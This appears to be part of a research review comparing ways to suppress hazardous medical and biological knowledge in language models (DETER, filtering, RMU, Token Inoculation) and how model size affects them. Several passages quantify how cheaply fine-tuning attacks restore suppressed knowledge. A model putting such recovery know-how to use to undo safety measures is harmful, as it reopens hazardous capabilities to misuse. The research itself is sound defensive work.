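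### Why suppression needs its own optimizer history

An optimizer rarely moves the parameters along the latest gradient alone. It keeps a running total of past gradients, called momentum, and adds each new gradient $g$ to it:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + g$$

With $\beta$ at 0.95, a gradient still has about 60% of its weight ten steps later. If suppression steps and ordinary steps shared one running total of gradients, each suppression gradient would keep influencing the ordinary steps after it. Suppression steps would also move partly along recent ordinary gradients, at several times the usual learning rate. DETER therefore keeps a separate total for each kind of step, which takes between a third and a half more memory.

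Glarou and Jaggi compared separate and shared histories under Muon, the optimizer in their main experiments, and under the more common AdamW. The table shows the rise in loss relative to an unfiltered model, and the amount of training needed for recovery as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering. Suppression was weaker in this comparison than in the main experiments.

| Optimizer and size | History | Biology papers | Medical papers | Recovery multiple |
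|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million | Separate | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
| Muon, 113 million | Shared | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |
| AdamW, 113 million | Separate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 |
| AdamW, 113 million | Shared | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79 |
| AdamW, 224 million | Separate | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 |
| AdamW, 224 million | Shared | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 |

Random guessing over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11.5, so a rise of 25 means the model gives the correct tokens in biology papers far less probability than random guessing would. Loss on general text hardly differed between the two versions, so a developer who checked only that would miss the harm. Nearly all the extra medical loss from sharing disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence that sharing suppresses medicine more strongly.

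Separate histories come from work on unlearning. *DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) gives a proof, under simplifying assumptions, that separate momentum lowers the upper bound on how much the parameters vary between runs. However, *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully separate histories helped only marginally when unlearning finished language models, and that the gradients for forgetting and retaining often don't conflict in such models. The much larger effect in DETER may reflect its schedule, which has one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones. Momentum is also only part of the explanation, because AdamW tracks the typical size of past gradients too, and sharing only that record severely damaged general performance at 113 million parameters.

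### Results at four sizes

In the main comparison, the attacker fine-tunes each model on medical papers from PubMed until the model predicts them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. All losses in the table are relative to that unfiltered model. The biology and medicine columns measure loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

| Model size | Method | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers | Recovery multiple |
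|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Filtering | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 1.00 |
| | Token filtering | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 1.26 |
| | RMU | +0.03 | +0.96 | +3.54 | 1.34 |
| | DETER | +0.02 | +1.01 | +3.94 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | Filtering | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 1.00 |
| | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 1.51 |
| | RMU | +0.04 | +0.78 | +3.61 | 1.43 |
| | DETER | +0.03 | +0.73 | +4.19 | 4.07 |
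| 521 million | Filtering | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 1.00 |
| | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 1.50 |
| | RMU | +0.04 | +1.01 | +5.10 | 1.40 |
| | DETER | +0.04 | +0.70 | +4.79 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 1.00 |
| | Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 2.16 |
| | RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 1.47 |
| | DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 20.36 |

RMU improves little on filtering alone at any size, although it starts from the same filtered model and processes as much medical text as DETER's suppression steps. At the two larger sizes, RMU raises the loss on medical answers more than DETER does, but the attacker undoes RMU's suppression about ten times faster than DETER's at 521 million parameters and fourteen times faster at 1.03 billion.

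Glarou and Jaggi also isolated the effect of timing at 521 million parameters by applying gradient ascent to the finished filtered model. They used the same medical documents and a penalty for drifting from the model's original predictions on retained text. General loss rose by 0.05, about as much as under DETER, but the recovery multiple was only 1.06. The same objective was therefore far more effective during pretraining than after it.

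The loss added by the suppression steps is the DETER row minus the filtering row at each model size. On biology answers, this added loss falls from 0.52 to 0.43, 0.30 and then 0.15 as the models grow, while on medical answers it stays between 2.5 and 3.5. So the spillover into biology shrinks while the suppression of medical knowledge stays strong. The weaker setting used for the largest model probably explains some of the last drop, but the first three sizes used identical settings.

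Other measures of retained ability are less encouraging. On exam questions outside biology and medicine, the suppression steps added 0.07 to the loss at 113 million parameters and 0.13 at 1.03 billion, so that damage did not shrink in the larger model. In the smallest model, DETER looked selective on exam answers but raised the loss on biology papers about 11% more than on medical papers. Selectivity on papers appeared only in larger models. Under AdamW, for example, the loss rose equally on both kinds of paper at 113 million parameters, but at 224 million, where suppression was also stronger, it rose four times as much on medical papers as on biology papers.

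The changed settings at 1.03 billion parameters probably make DETER's lead look smaller. Glarou and Jaggi weakened DETER's suppression and made token filtering stricter to keep general performance comparable across model sizes. DETER still raised general loss less, by 0.01 against 0.06 for token filtering and RMU.

### Three ways of counting the recovery cost

Each multiple in the table is relative to an amount of training that also changes with model size. The next table lists the multiples with the token counts and the amount of training DETER uses as a share of pretraining, calculated from 20 tokens per parameter.

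| | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETER, tokens to recover | 0.39 million | 0.47 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |
| Filtering, tokens to recover | 0.13 million | 0.12 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| DETER as a multiple of filtering | 3.05 | 4.07 | 13.53 | 20.36 |
| DETER as a share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.010% |

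From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER rises 5.4-fold, while its multiple over filtering rises 6.7-fold. The multiple rises faster because filtering takes slightly fewer tokens to undo in the largest model. If filtering had taken as many tokens to undo at 1.03 billion parameters as at 113 million, DETER's multiple there would be about 16 instead of 20. The drop in filtering's token count is less than one step of the attacker's fine-tuning, so it could easily be noise.

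The denominator, filtering's token count, distorts the multiple more for the AdamW models. Between 113 and 224 million parameters, DETER's token count rose by only a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.64 million, but the multiple rose by nearly three-quarters, partly because filtering's count fell from 0.27 to 0.19 million. The larger model also had stronger suppression, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

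As a share of pretraining, the training needed to restore target-domain knowledge after DETER falls, rises and falls again as models grow, ending about two-fifths lower than it began. By this measure, a larger model is no harder to restore. But filtering's share falls more than tenfold over the same range, so the training needed to undo DETER comes much closer to keeping pace with pretraining. Rathi and Radford found a falling share for every method they tested.

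Most of the growth happens between 224 and 521 million parameters, where the token count more than triples. The increases on either side are 21% and 32%. Glarou and Jaggi did only one pretraining run per size, so they can't tell whether something changes between those sizes or whether one run came out unusually well.

Larger models also get more suppression. With one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps, the smallest model gets about 140 suppression steps and the largest about 1,260. A developer who scales everything together would naturally use this schedule, but the extra suppression may partly explain the rising token count.

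### Stronger suppression and later starts

Testing only one suppression strength at each size could miss a worse trade-off, so Glarou and Jaggi varied the strength $c$ at 113, 224 and 521 million parameters, in runs where suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining. Up to a certain strength, stronger suppression made the suppressed knowledge much harder to restore and barely raised the general loss. Beyond that, the general loss climbed and the difficulty of restoring the knowledge hardly changed.

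This frontier improved with size. For the same rise in general loss, larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover the suppressed knowledge, and the most fine-tuning needed at any point on the curve also rose. The multiples are reliable here because the fine-tuning needed after filtering was nearly constant across the three sizes. The frontier is better evidence for an effect of size than the main table because it doesn't depend on one choice of suppression strength. However, it covers only general text, and a frontier drawn against biology might look different.

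Starting DETER later in pretraining made its suppression harder to undo at every model size. Runs that started later took suppression steps at shorter intervals, so the number of these steps stayed the same, and Glarou and Jaggi chose $c$ to keep general loss about equal across runs.

| Model size | Recovery multiple, from the start | Recovery multiple, from 60% | Biology answers, from the start | Biology answers, from 60% |
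|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.67 | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.78 | +0.73 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | 16.01 | +0.70 | +1.02 |

The shorter interval doesn't explain the advantage of a late start. When the smallest model took suppression steps at that interval from the beginning, its multiple was only 2.77, despite two and a half times as many steps.

Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more favorable as models grow, and suggest that larger models separate medicine from other subjects sooner. The biology results support this conclusion, since starting early instead of late lowers biology loss by 0.17 at 113 million parameters and by 0.32 at 521 million. The recovery multiples don't show the same trend. The early-start multiple is 83% of the late-start multiple at 113 million parameters, 60% at 224 million and 85% at 521 million. The argument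 for starting early in a large model therefore depends on the benefit to biology.

DETER's models train on filtered text throughout, and only the suppression steps start late. The result is therefore compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering worked far less well when it began late, because the model in those runs learned from medical text until filtering began.

The method also seems to need filtering. At 113 million parameters, suppression without filtering still made medical knowledge harder to restore, but the trade-off against general loss was much worse. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering matters more as models grow, because a large model might have enough capacity to learn medicine from ordinary training despite the suppression steps. They haven't tested this in larger models. Also at 113 million parameters, they tried suppressing only the medical tokens in each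 document, which lowered the recovery multiple from 3.05 to between 2.43 and 2.94 and at best slightly reduced the harm to biology.

### What an attacker still recovers

A small attack defeated every method in these experiments. The largest DETER model was restored with 2.09 million tokens, which amount to perhaps 250 research papers. Processing them took about 51 steps and roughly $10^{16}$ operations, or less than a minute on one modern data-center chip. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked resisted about 305 million tokens, though on a harder test of recovery.

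DETER's lead over token filtering also looks less durable on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 8 million tokens at 521 million parameters and 16 million at 1.03 billion. The DETER models remained worse at medical answers than the models with document filtering alone, by a larger margin at the larger size. But by the end they were no worse than the models with token filtering, and DETER's lead disappeared sooner at 1.03 billion parameters than at 521 million. On PubMed papers, by contrast, undoing DETER took about nine times as much training as undoing token filtering at both sizes. Glarou and Jaggi propose running DETER's suppression steps on top of a token filter, but leave this to future work.

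When fine-tuning on medical papers first brought each model down to the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers, the smallest DETER model's loss on medical answers was still 2.84 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 2.14 for token filtering. At 521 million parameters the two were nearly level, at 2.32 and 2.34, although the attacker had used almost nine times as many tokens on the DETER model. The attack restored some of that model's medical knowledge but made it worse at general questions, raising its excess loss on them from 0.28 to 0.71, so an attacker who needs a generally capable model would have more work to do.

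Slow recovery is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that rescaling a model's weights without changing its outputs can speed up or slow down recovery. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the attacker's learning rate and schedule but did not try rescaling the DETER models first.

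Medical text is unusually plentiful for a suppression target. If each suppression step uses a full-sized batch, the largest model processes about 410 million tokens of medical text in those steps, nine times as many as the smallest. The specialist literature on weapons-relevant virology is small, so a developer scaling up DETER to suppress it would have to repeat the same papers many times or add ordinary virology to the suppression set. Adding ordinary virology would train the model directly against the adjacent domain.

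## What could make an advantage grow or shrink with size

DETER's lead over filtering grew with model size, and so did Token Inoculation's lead over RMU. Researchers have suggested two reasons why it might be easier to suppress hazardous knowledge in larger models without losing useful ability. Larger models may represent hazardous and harmless knowledge more separately, so removing the hazardous knowledge does less damage to the rest. They may also contain more knowledge about the hazard, which could help them identify what to refuse. Few experiments have tested either idea while varying model size, and differences in how researchers set up comparisons can produce similar trends.

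### Keeping subjects apart inside the model

A model represents each feature of a text, such as its being about viruses, roughly as a direction in the space of its activations. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes how models represent more features than this space has dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. An edit along one direction then also changes whatever overlaps with it. If $N$ features share $M$ dimensions and $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, the largest overlap has a lower limit:

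$$\max_{i \neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

An overlap of 0 means two directions are independent, and 1 means they are the same. When $N$ is much larger than $M$, the limit is about $1/\sqrt{M}$. Rathi and Radford's smallest model has 448 dimensions and their largest has 2,048, so the limit falls from about .047 to .022. Wider models have room to keep features further apart, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they do.

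Extra width reduces only the overlap between topics that comes from a lack of space in the model. Hazardous and ordinary virology also overlap in content, and a model has to use those connections to predict text well. Greater size might therefore protect knowledge of history or law much more than knowledge of ordinary virology.

The best evidence that separation matters is Wybitul and colleagues' experiment on six 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. Training switched from the ordinary method to SGTM, the localization method that stores target knowledge in reserved parameters, for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps. The team didn't delete the reserved parameters, because it wanted to study only the separation that SGTM produces. On all three measures of the final layer's activations, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of SGTM increased, with the biggest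 change between 40% and 60%.

The team then unlearned biology from all six models with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on the target tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The table shows how much more damage unlearning did to the least separated model than to the most separated ones, once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

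| Unlearning method | Damage to general subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
| RMU | 4 times as much | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularization | 1.3 times as much | Somewhat more, within overlapping errors |

The adjacent subjects here (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) matter most for dual-use biology. Separation shows a clear benefit for them only with weighted gradient ascent. RMU did so little damage to these subjects that the team thinks its experiment couldn't detect a difference, so separation may still help with RMU.

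SGTM also concentrates biology in a small part of the network. The unlearning methods were not given the location of that part, but knowledge stored in one place may still be easier to remove for reasons unrelated to overlap. The experiment supports the claim that separation reduces damage, but it does not test whether larger models separate subjects better, because all six models were the same size.

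### Whether larger models separate subjects better

Researchers have measured separation directly across model sizes, but for simpler things than fields of knowledge. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) examined the open Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found that larger models kept information about sequences of two or three tokens more distinct. All the models were trained on the same text, so extra data is unlikely to explain the trend.

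*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examined something somewhat closer to knowledge, namely how Gemma 2 models solve puzzles that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a small set of attention heads represented this fact distinctly. The 2-billion-parameter model had a weaker, noisier version of the same mechanism. Both results fit the idea that separation improves with size, but neither measured the distance between a hazardous field and its neighbors.

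Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models separate medicine from other subjects sooner in pretraining. Early on, a model may use the same features to predict medical text and everything else, so gradient ascent on medicine damages both. They haven't checked this by examining the models' activations, but list it as future work.

"Sooner" means after a smaller share of pretraining, and larger models see far more text in the same share. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 521-million-parameter model has processed as much text after 22% of its training as the 113-million-parameter model processes in total. If both models started to separate medicine after the same number of tokens, the larger one would still seem to do it much earlier. Training the small model on as much text as the large one, then varying when suppression starts, would help distinguish the effect of parameters from the effect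 of data.

There is some evidence that adding training data about a concept helps a model represent it more separately from others, even when model size stays fixed. In a toy experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained tiny networks to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The directions of features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding examples of those features reduced the overlap. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of toxic text from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. Models that had seen more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, and shifting their activations away from it gave a better balance between reducing toxic output and keeping general ability.

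If hazardous biology behaves like toxicity, a larger model trained on proportionally more text would separate it better from useful knowledge, even if the extra parameters made no difference. Filtering would make the separation worse, because it leaves little hazardous biology in the training data. However, toxicity is a manner of writing that can appear in any subject, so it may be easier to separate from useful knowledge than weapons-relevant virology is.

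### Whether larger models lose less

If larger models separate knowledge better, they should also lose less of it when a developer changes them. Research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new, once seemed to support this. Dyer and Lewkowycz (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that large pretrained networks forgot less than networks trained from scratch, and that forgetting decreased as model size and the amount of pretraining data increased. The pretrained networks also represented different image classes along more nearly independent directions.

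But a more recent test on language models found no such protection. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. Reaching high accuracy on the new task substantially lowered scores on earlier benchmarks at all three sizes. These models come from the same family as the ones in the Token Inoculation study, so any general protection from size should have appeared here too. Learning a new task differs from unlearning a subject, though, and the losses might follow another pattern when the developer also trains on retained text.

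The relationship between model size and recovery after unlearning is no more consistent. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how much apparently forgotten knowledge returned when the researchers changed the prompt, as a proportion of what the model could still answer. For facts about Harry Potter, larger models recovered less under both unlearning methods, with correlations between size and recovery of −.92 and −.96. For facts about politicians, larger models recovered more under one of those methods, with a correlation of .87.

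That method also barely worked on the largest models when the target was politicians. It lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, from 55.5%, while gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered it by 26.1 points. If size mattered mainly because larger models keep different kinds of knowledge more separate, its effect shouldn't reverse between subjects. The subject and the unlearning method seem to matter at least as much as size.

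### Knowing what to refuse

Separation should help most with methods that remove knowledge. For refusal, Lee and colleagues propose that a model's refusals are more precise when it has the knowledge to answer the questions. They compared plain refusal training with Token Inoculation on Qwen2.5-14B by ordering questions along the main direction in the model's activations, which ran from ordinary virology to hazardous biology.

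After plain refusal training, the model was equally likely to refuse a virology question and a hazardous question at the same point on this line. After Token Inoculation, it refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions at the dangerous end of the line, but only about a third of the virology questions at that end. Of all 166 virology questions, the model refused 97 after plain refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation.

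To test whether knowledge causes the difference, the team varied how many of the 2,000 hazardous training questions had correct answers. They used five levels from 30% to 100%, with five random seeds at each, and kept the refusals, harmless data and training settings the same. They excluded one of the 25 runs because it fell outside their limits on refusal rates. In the other 24, accuracy on hazardous questions with the special token had a rank correlation of .54 with refusal selectivity, which measures how far a model confines its refusals to hazardous questions. When the training answers were several sentences long instead of a single letter, the correlation was .68 across 15 runs.

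The experiment is stronger than a comparison of ready-made models because the team randomly assigned the share of correct answers. But both correlations use the accuracy each model ended up with, which the team did not assign. In the version with longer answers, the correlation with the assigned share was lower, at .52, and only just statistically significant.

The wrong answers also may not have changed the model's knowledge. Two thousand wrong answer letters are unlikely to erase biology learned from a large pretraining corpus. They may instead have taught the model that answers after the token are unreliable, which would make the contrast between answering and refusing less informative. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on correct hazardous answers than for the broader claim that more knowledgeable models refuse more selectively.

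Those runs all used 14-billion-parameter models. The explanation predicts that refusal becomes more selective with size, because the larger Qwen2.5 models start with more hazardous knowledge. Token Inoculation does score best at 14 billion parameters. Plain refusal training doesn't fit the prediction, since its average SU-F1 in the main comparison was .57 at 1.5 billion parameters, .19 at 7 billion and .42 at 14 billion, even though these models started with the same knowledge as the ones given Token Inoculation. Knowledge apparently helps only if the training gets the model to use it when deciding what to refuse.

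### Why a model without the knowledge can still refuse

By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that a model that had learned very little medicine was better at refusing medical questions. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary instructions. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary instructions.

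The other filters did not have this advantage. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. When the team trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, token removal was again clearly best, loss masking matched the unfiltered model, and document filtering was slightly behind.

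Rathi and Radford suggest that token-filtered models learn to distinguish material they have trained on from material they haven't. The order of the results fits this explanation. Token removal leaves almost no medical words in the training data, so their unfamiliarity is a clear cue to refuse. Loss masking weakens the cue because the words still appear as context. Document filtering weakens it further because medical words remain in the articles it keeps, and the model has too little medical knowledge to compensate.

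Token-filtered models got better at recognizing medical text as they grew. The team trained simple classifiers on the activations of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to tell medical tokens from others. The classifiers did worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the gap narrowed with size. Larger filtered models can therefore recognize a field they know little about, at least when they only have to separate it from all other text.

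In a test of whether classifiers could separate neurology papers from infectious-disease papers, two subjects within the filtered field, models with token filtering did substantially worse than unfiltered models and models with document filtering. But all of the models could tell either subject from non-medical text about equally well.

A difference between the tests could reconcile the two sets of results. Rathi and Radford's refusal test required models to separate health questions from general instructions, which is easy if one group is unfamiliar to the model. Lee and colleagues' test required a distinction within biology, where knowing the subject should help. The results don't contradict each other, because Rathi and Radford didn't test whether their models also refused harmless biology questions.

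There is little evidence for this explanation, however. The test on neurology and infectious disease used only 61-million-parameter models, so it can't show whether that gap also narrows with size. A direct test would train filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering questions about neurology.

How well a model can refuse should also depend on what the filter removes. Rathi and Radford's filter also removes virology, so a model trained this way might refuse a student's question as readily as an attacker's. If the developer removed only weapons-relevant virology, the model would be familiar with ordinary virology, and unfamiliarity might again be a useful cue for when to refuse. But then the classifier that filters the data, rather than the model, would have to make the fine distinction between the two kinds of virology.

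### Why RMU seems to behave differently in each study

RMU's results across sizes differ from one study to another.

| | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1.5 to 14 billion |
| Starting model | Probably unfiltered | Filtered by document | Finished chat model |
| Settings | Same at every size | Retuned at each size | Only the steering coefficient tuned |
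| Result as models grow | Falls further behind filtering under attack | Takes 1.3 to 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering | SU-F1 stays between .63 and .69 |

Rathi and Radford don't say which models they applied RMU to, but they present it as an alternative to filtering, which implies that the models were unfiltered. Their results also suggest this. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took only two-thirds as many tokens as undoing document filtering. If the models had already been filtered, RMU would have had to weaken the filter's protection. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to document-filtered models, undoing it always took more tokens than undoing the filter alone.

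The starting model can explain why RMU does better than filtering in one study and worse in the other, but not why RMU gets worse relative to filtering as size increases in only one of them. The amount of training may explain this. Rathi and Radford ran RMU for 1,000 steps at every size with a batch size of 8,192. If that batch size is in tokens, as their others are, each model processed about 8 million tokens of medical text, or 0.7% of pretraining for the smallest model and 0.02% for the largest.

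Glarou and Jaggi instead gave RMU as much medical text as DETER's suppression steps used, so the amount grew ninefold from their smallest model to their largest. A fixed amount of unlearning might be easier to undo in a larger model. Rathi and Radford trained well past the point where the loss on medical text began to level off, so more steps might not have raised that loss much, but the extra steps could still have made the unlearning harder to undo.

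In Glarou and Jaggi's search, the best learning rate for RMU, like the best retain weight, fell with model size, from .001 at 113 million parameters to .00015 at 1.03 billion. The choice of optimizer for RMU mattered much less. Switching from Muon to AdamW at the two largest sizes changed the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo RMU by less than 5%.

The two teams also chose different texts. Rathi and Radford trained RMU against PubMed papers, the same kind of text the attacker later used, and protected its performance on books from Project Gutenberg. Glarou and Jaggi used medical web pages and protected performance on the filtered web corpus. Training against PubMed may have disrupted the style of medical papers as well as their content. That would help explain why, in Rathi and Radford's study, RMU's loss started so high and fell so quickly.

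In Lee and colleagues' comparison, RMU suppresses more hazardous knowledge at the largest model size but preserves less virology knowledge, so it doesn't get worse overall. Their averages imply that it removed about 57% of hazardous accuracy and kept 80% of virology accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, and that it removed 71% and kept 67% at 14 billion. The configuration chosen at 14 billion could be another point on the same safety-utility frontier, in which case the greater loss of virology accuracy is weak evidence about whether RMU works less well in larger models.

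Model family affected the score more than size did. RMU's SU-F1 was .69 on Qwen2.5-14B and .55 on Phi-4-14B, a larger gap than between any two Qwen sizes. Llama 3.1-8B scored .46, and its results varied widely between runs. Families differ in training data and layer structure, so a trend across families could reflect those differences instead of size.

### How the choice of rival changes the trend

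A method's advantage can grow because the method improves, its rival gets worse, or both improve at different rates. DETER is a simple example because its recovery cost can be divided by each rival's in the same study.

| Rival | DETER's multiple at 113 million | DETER's multiple at 1.03 billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 3.1 | 20.4 | 6.7 times |
| RMU on filtered models | 2.3 | 13.9 | 6.1 times |
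| Token filtering | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 times |

The DETER models are the same in every row, but DETER's lead grows much less against token filtering because token filtering also gets harder to undo as model size increases. The settings for both methods changed at the largest size, so the exact growth is uncertain. The last row is still the most useful for a developer choosing between the best available methods, because it compares DETER with the strongest alternative at that size.

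DETER's lead over RMU would probably look larger if RMU were applied to an unfiltered model. If undoing RMU then took two-thirds as many tokens as undoing document filtering, as it did in Rathi and Radford's largest model, DETER's multiple at 1.03 billion parameters would be about 30 instead of 14. Changing the comparison alone would double the apparent advantage, though this is a rough estimate because it combines results from two studies.

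Trends also depend on how quickly the unmodified model improves with size. Filtering's slowdown grows with size because unfiltered models improve faster on medical text than filtered ones. Anything that weakens the larger unfiltered models, such as poor optimizer settings, would make filtering look less effective at those sizes. Rathi and Radford stopped using Muon after finding that it left larger models undertrained, while Glarou and Jaggi used Muon with a correction to the size of its updates. Although both teams used nearly the same architecture and web corpus, their unmodified models may have improved at different rates.

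### What could reverse the trends

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could eventually weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering's effectiveness might follow a U-shaped curve, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that a filter misses, or from examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters. Their own largest model has 1.8 billion, so they can't show whether such a reversal happens or at what size.

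Filtering may also get harder for the most capable models because good labels for their training data are harder to get. Rathi and Radford relied on labels from models far more capable than any they trained. A company training its strongest model has no stronger one to label the data. An existing model may be able to recognize an ordinary virology paper, but judging whether an unusual technique could help someone build a weapon may require as much expertise as the new model will have.
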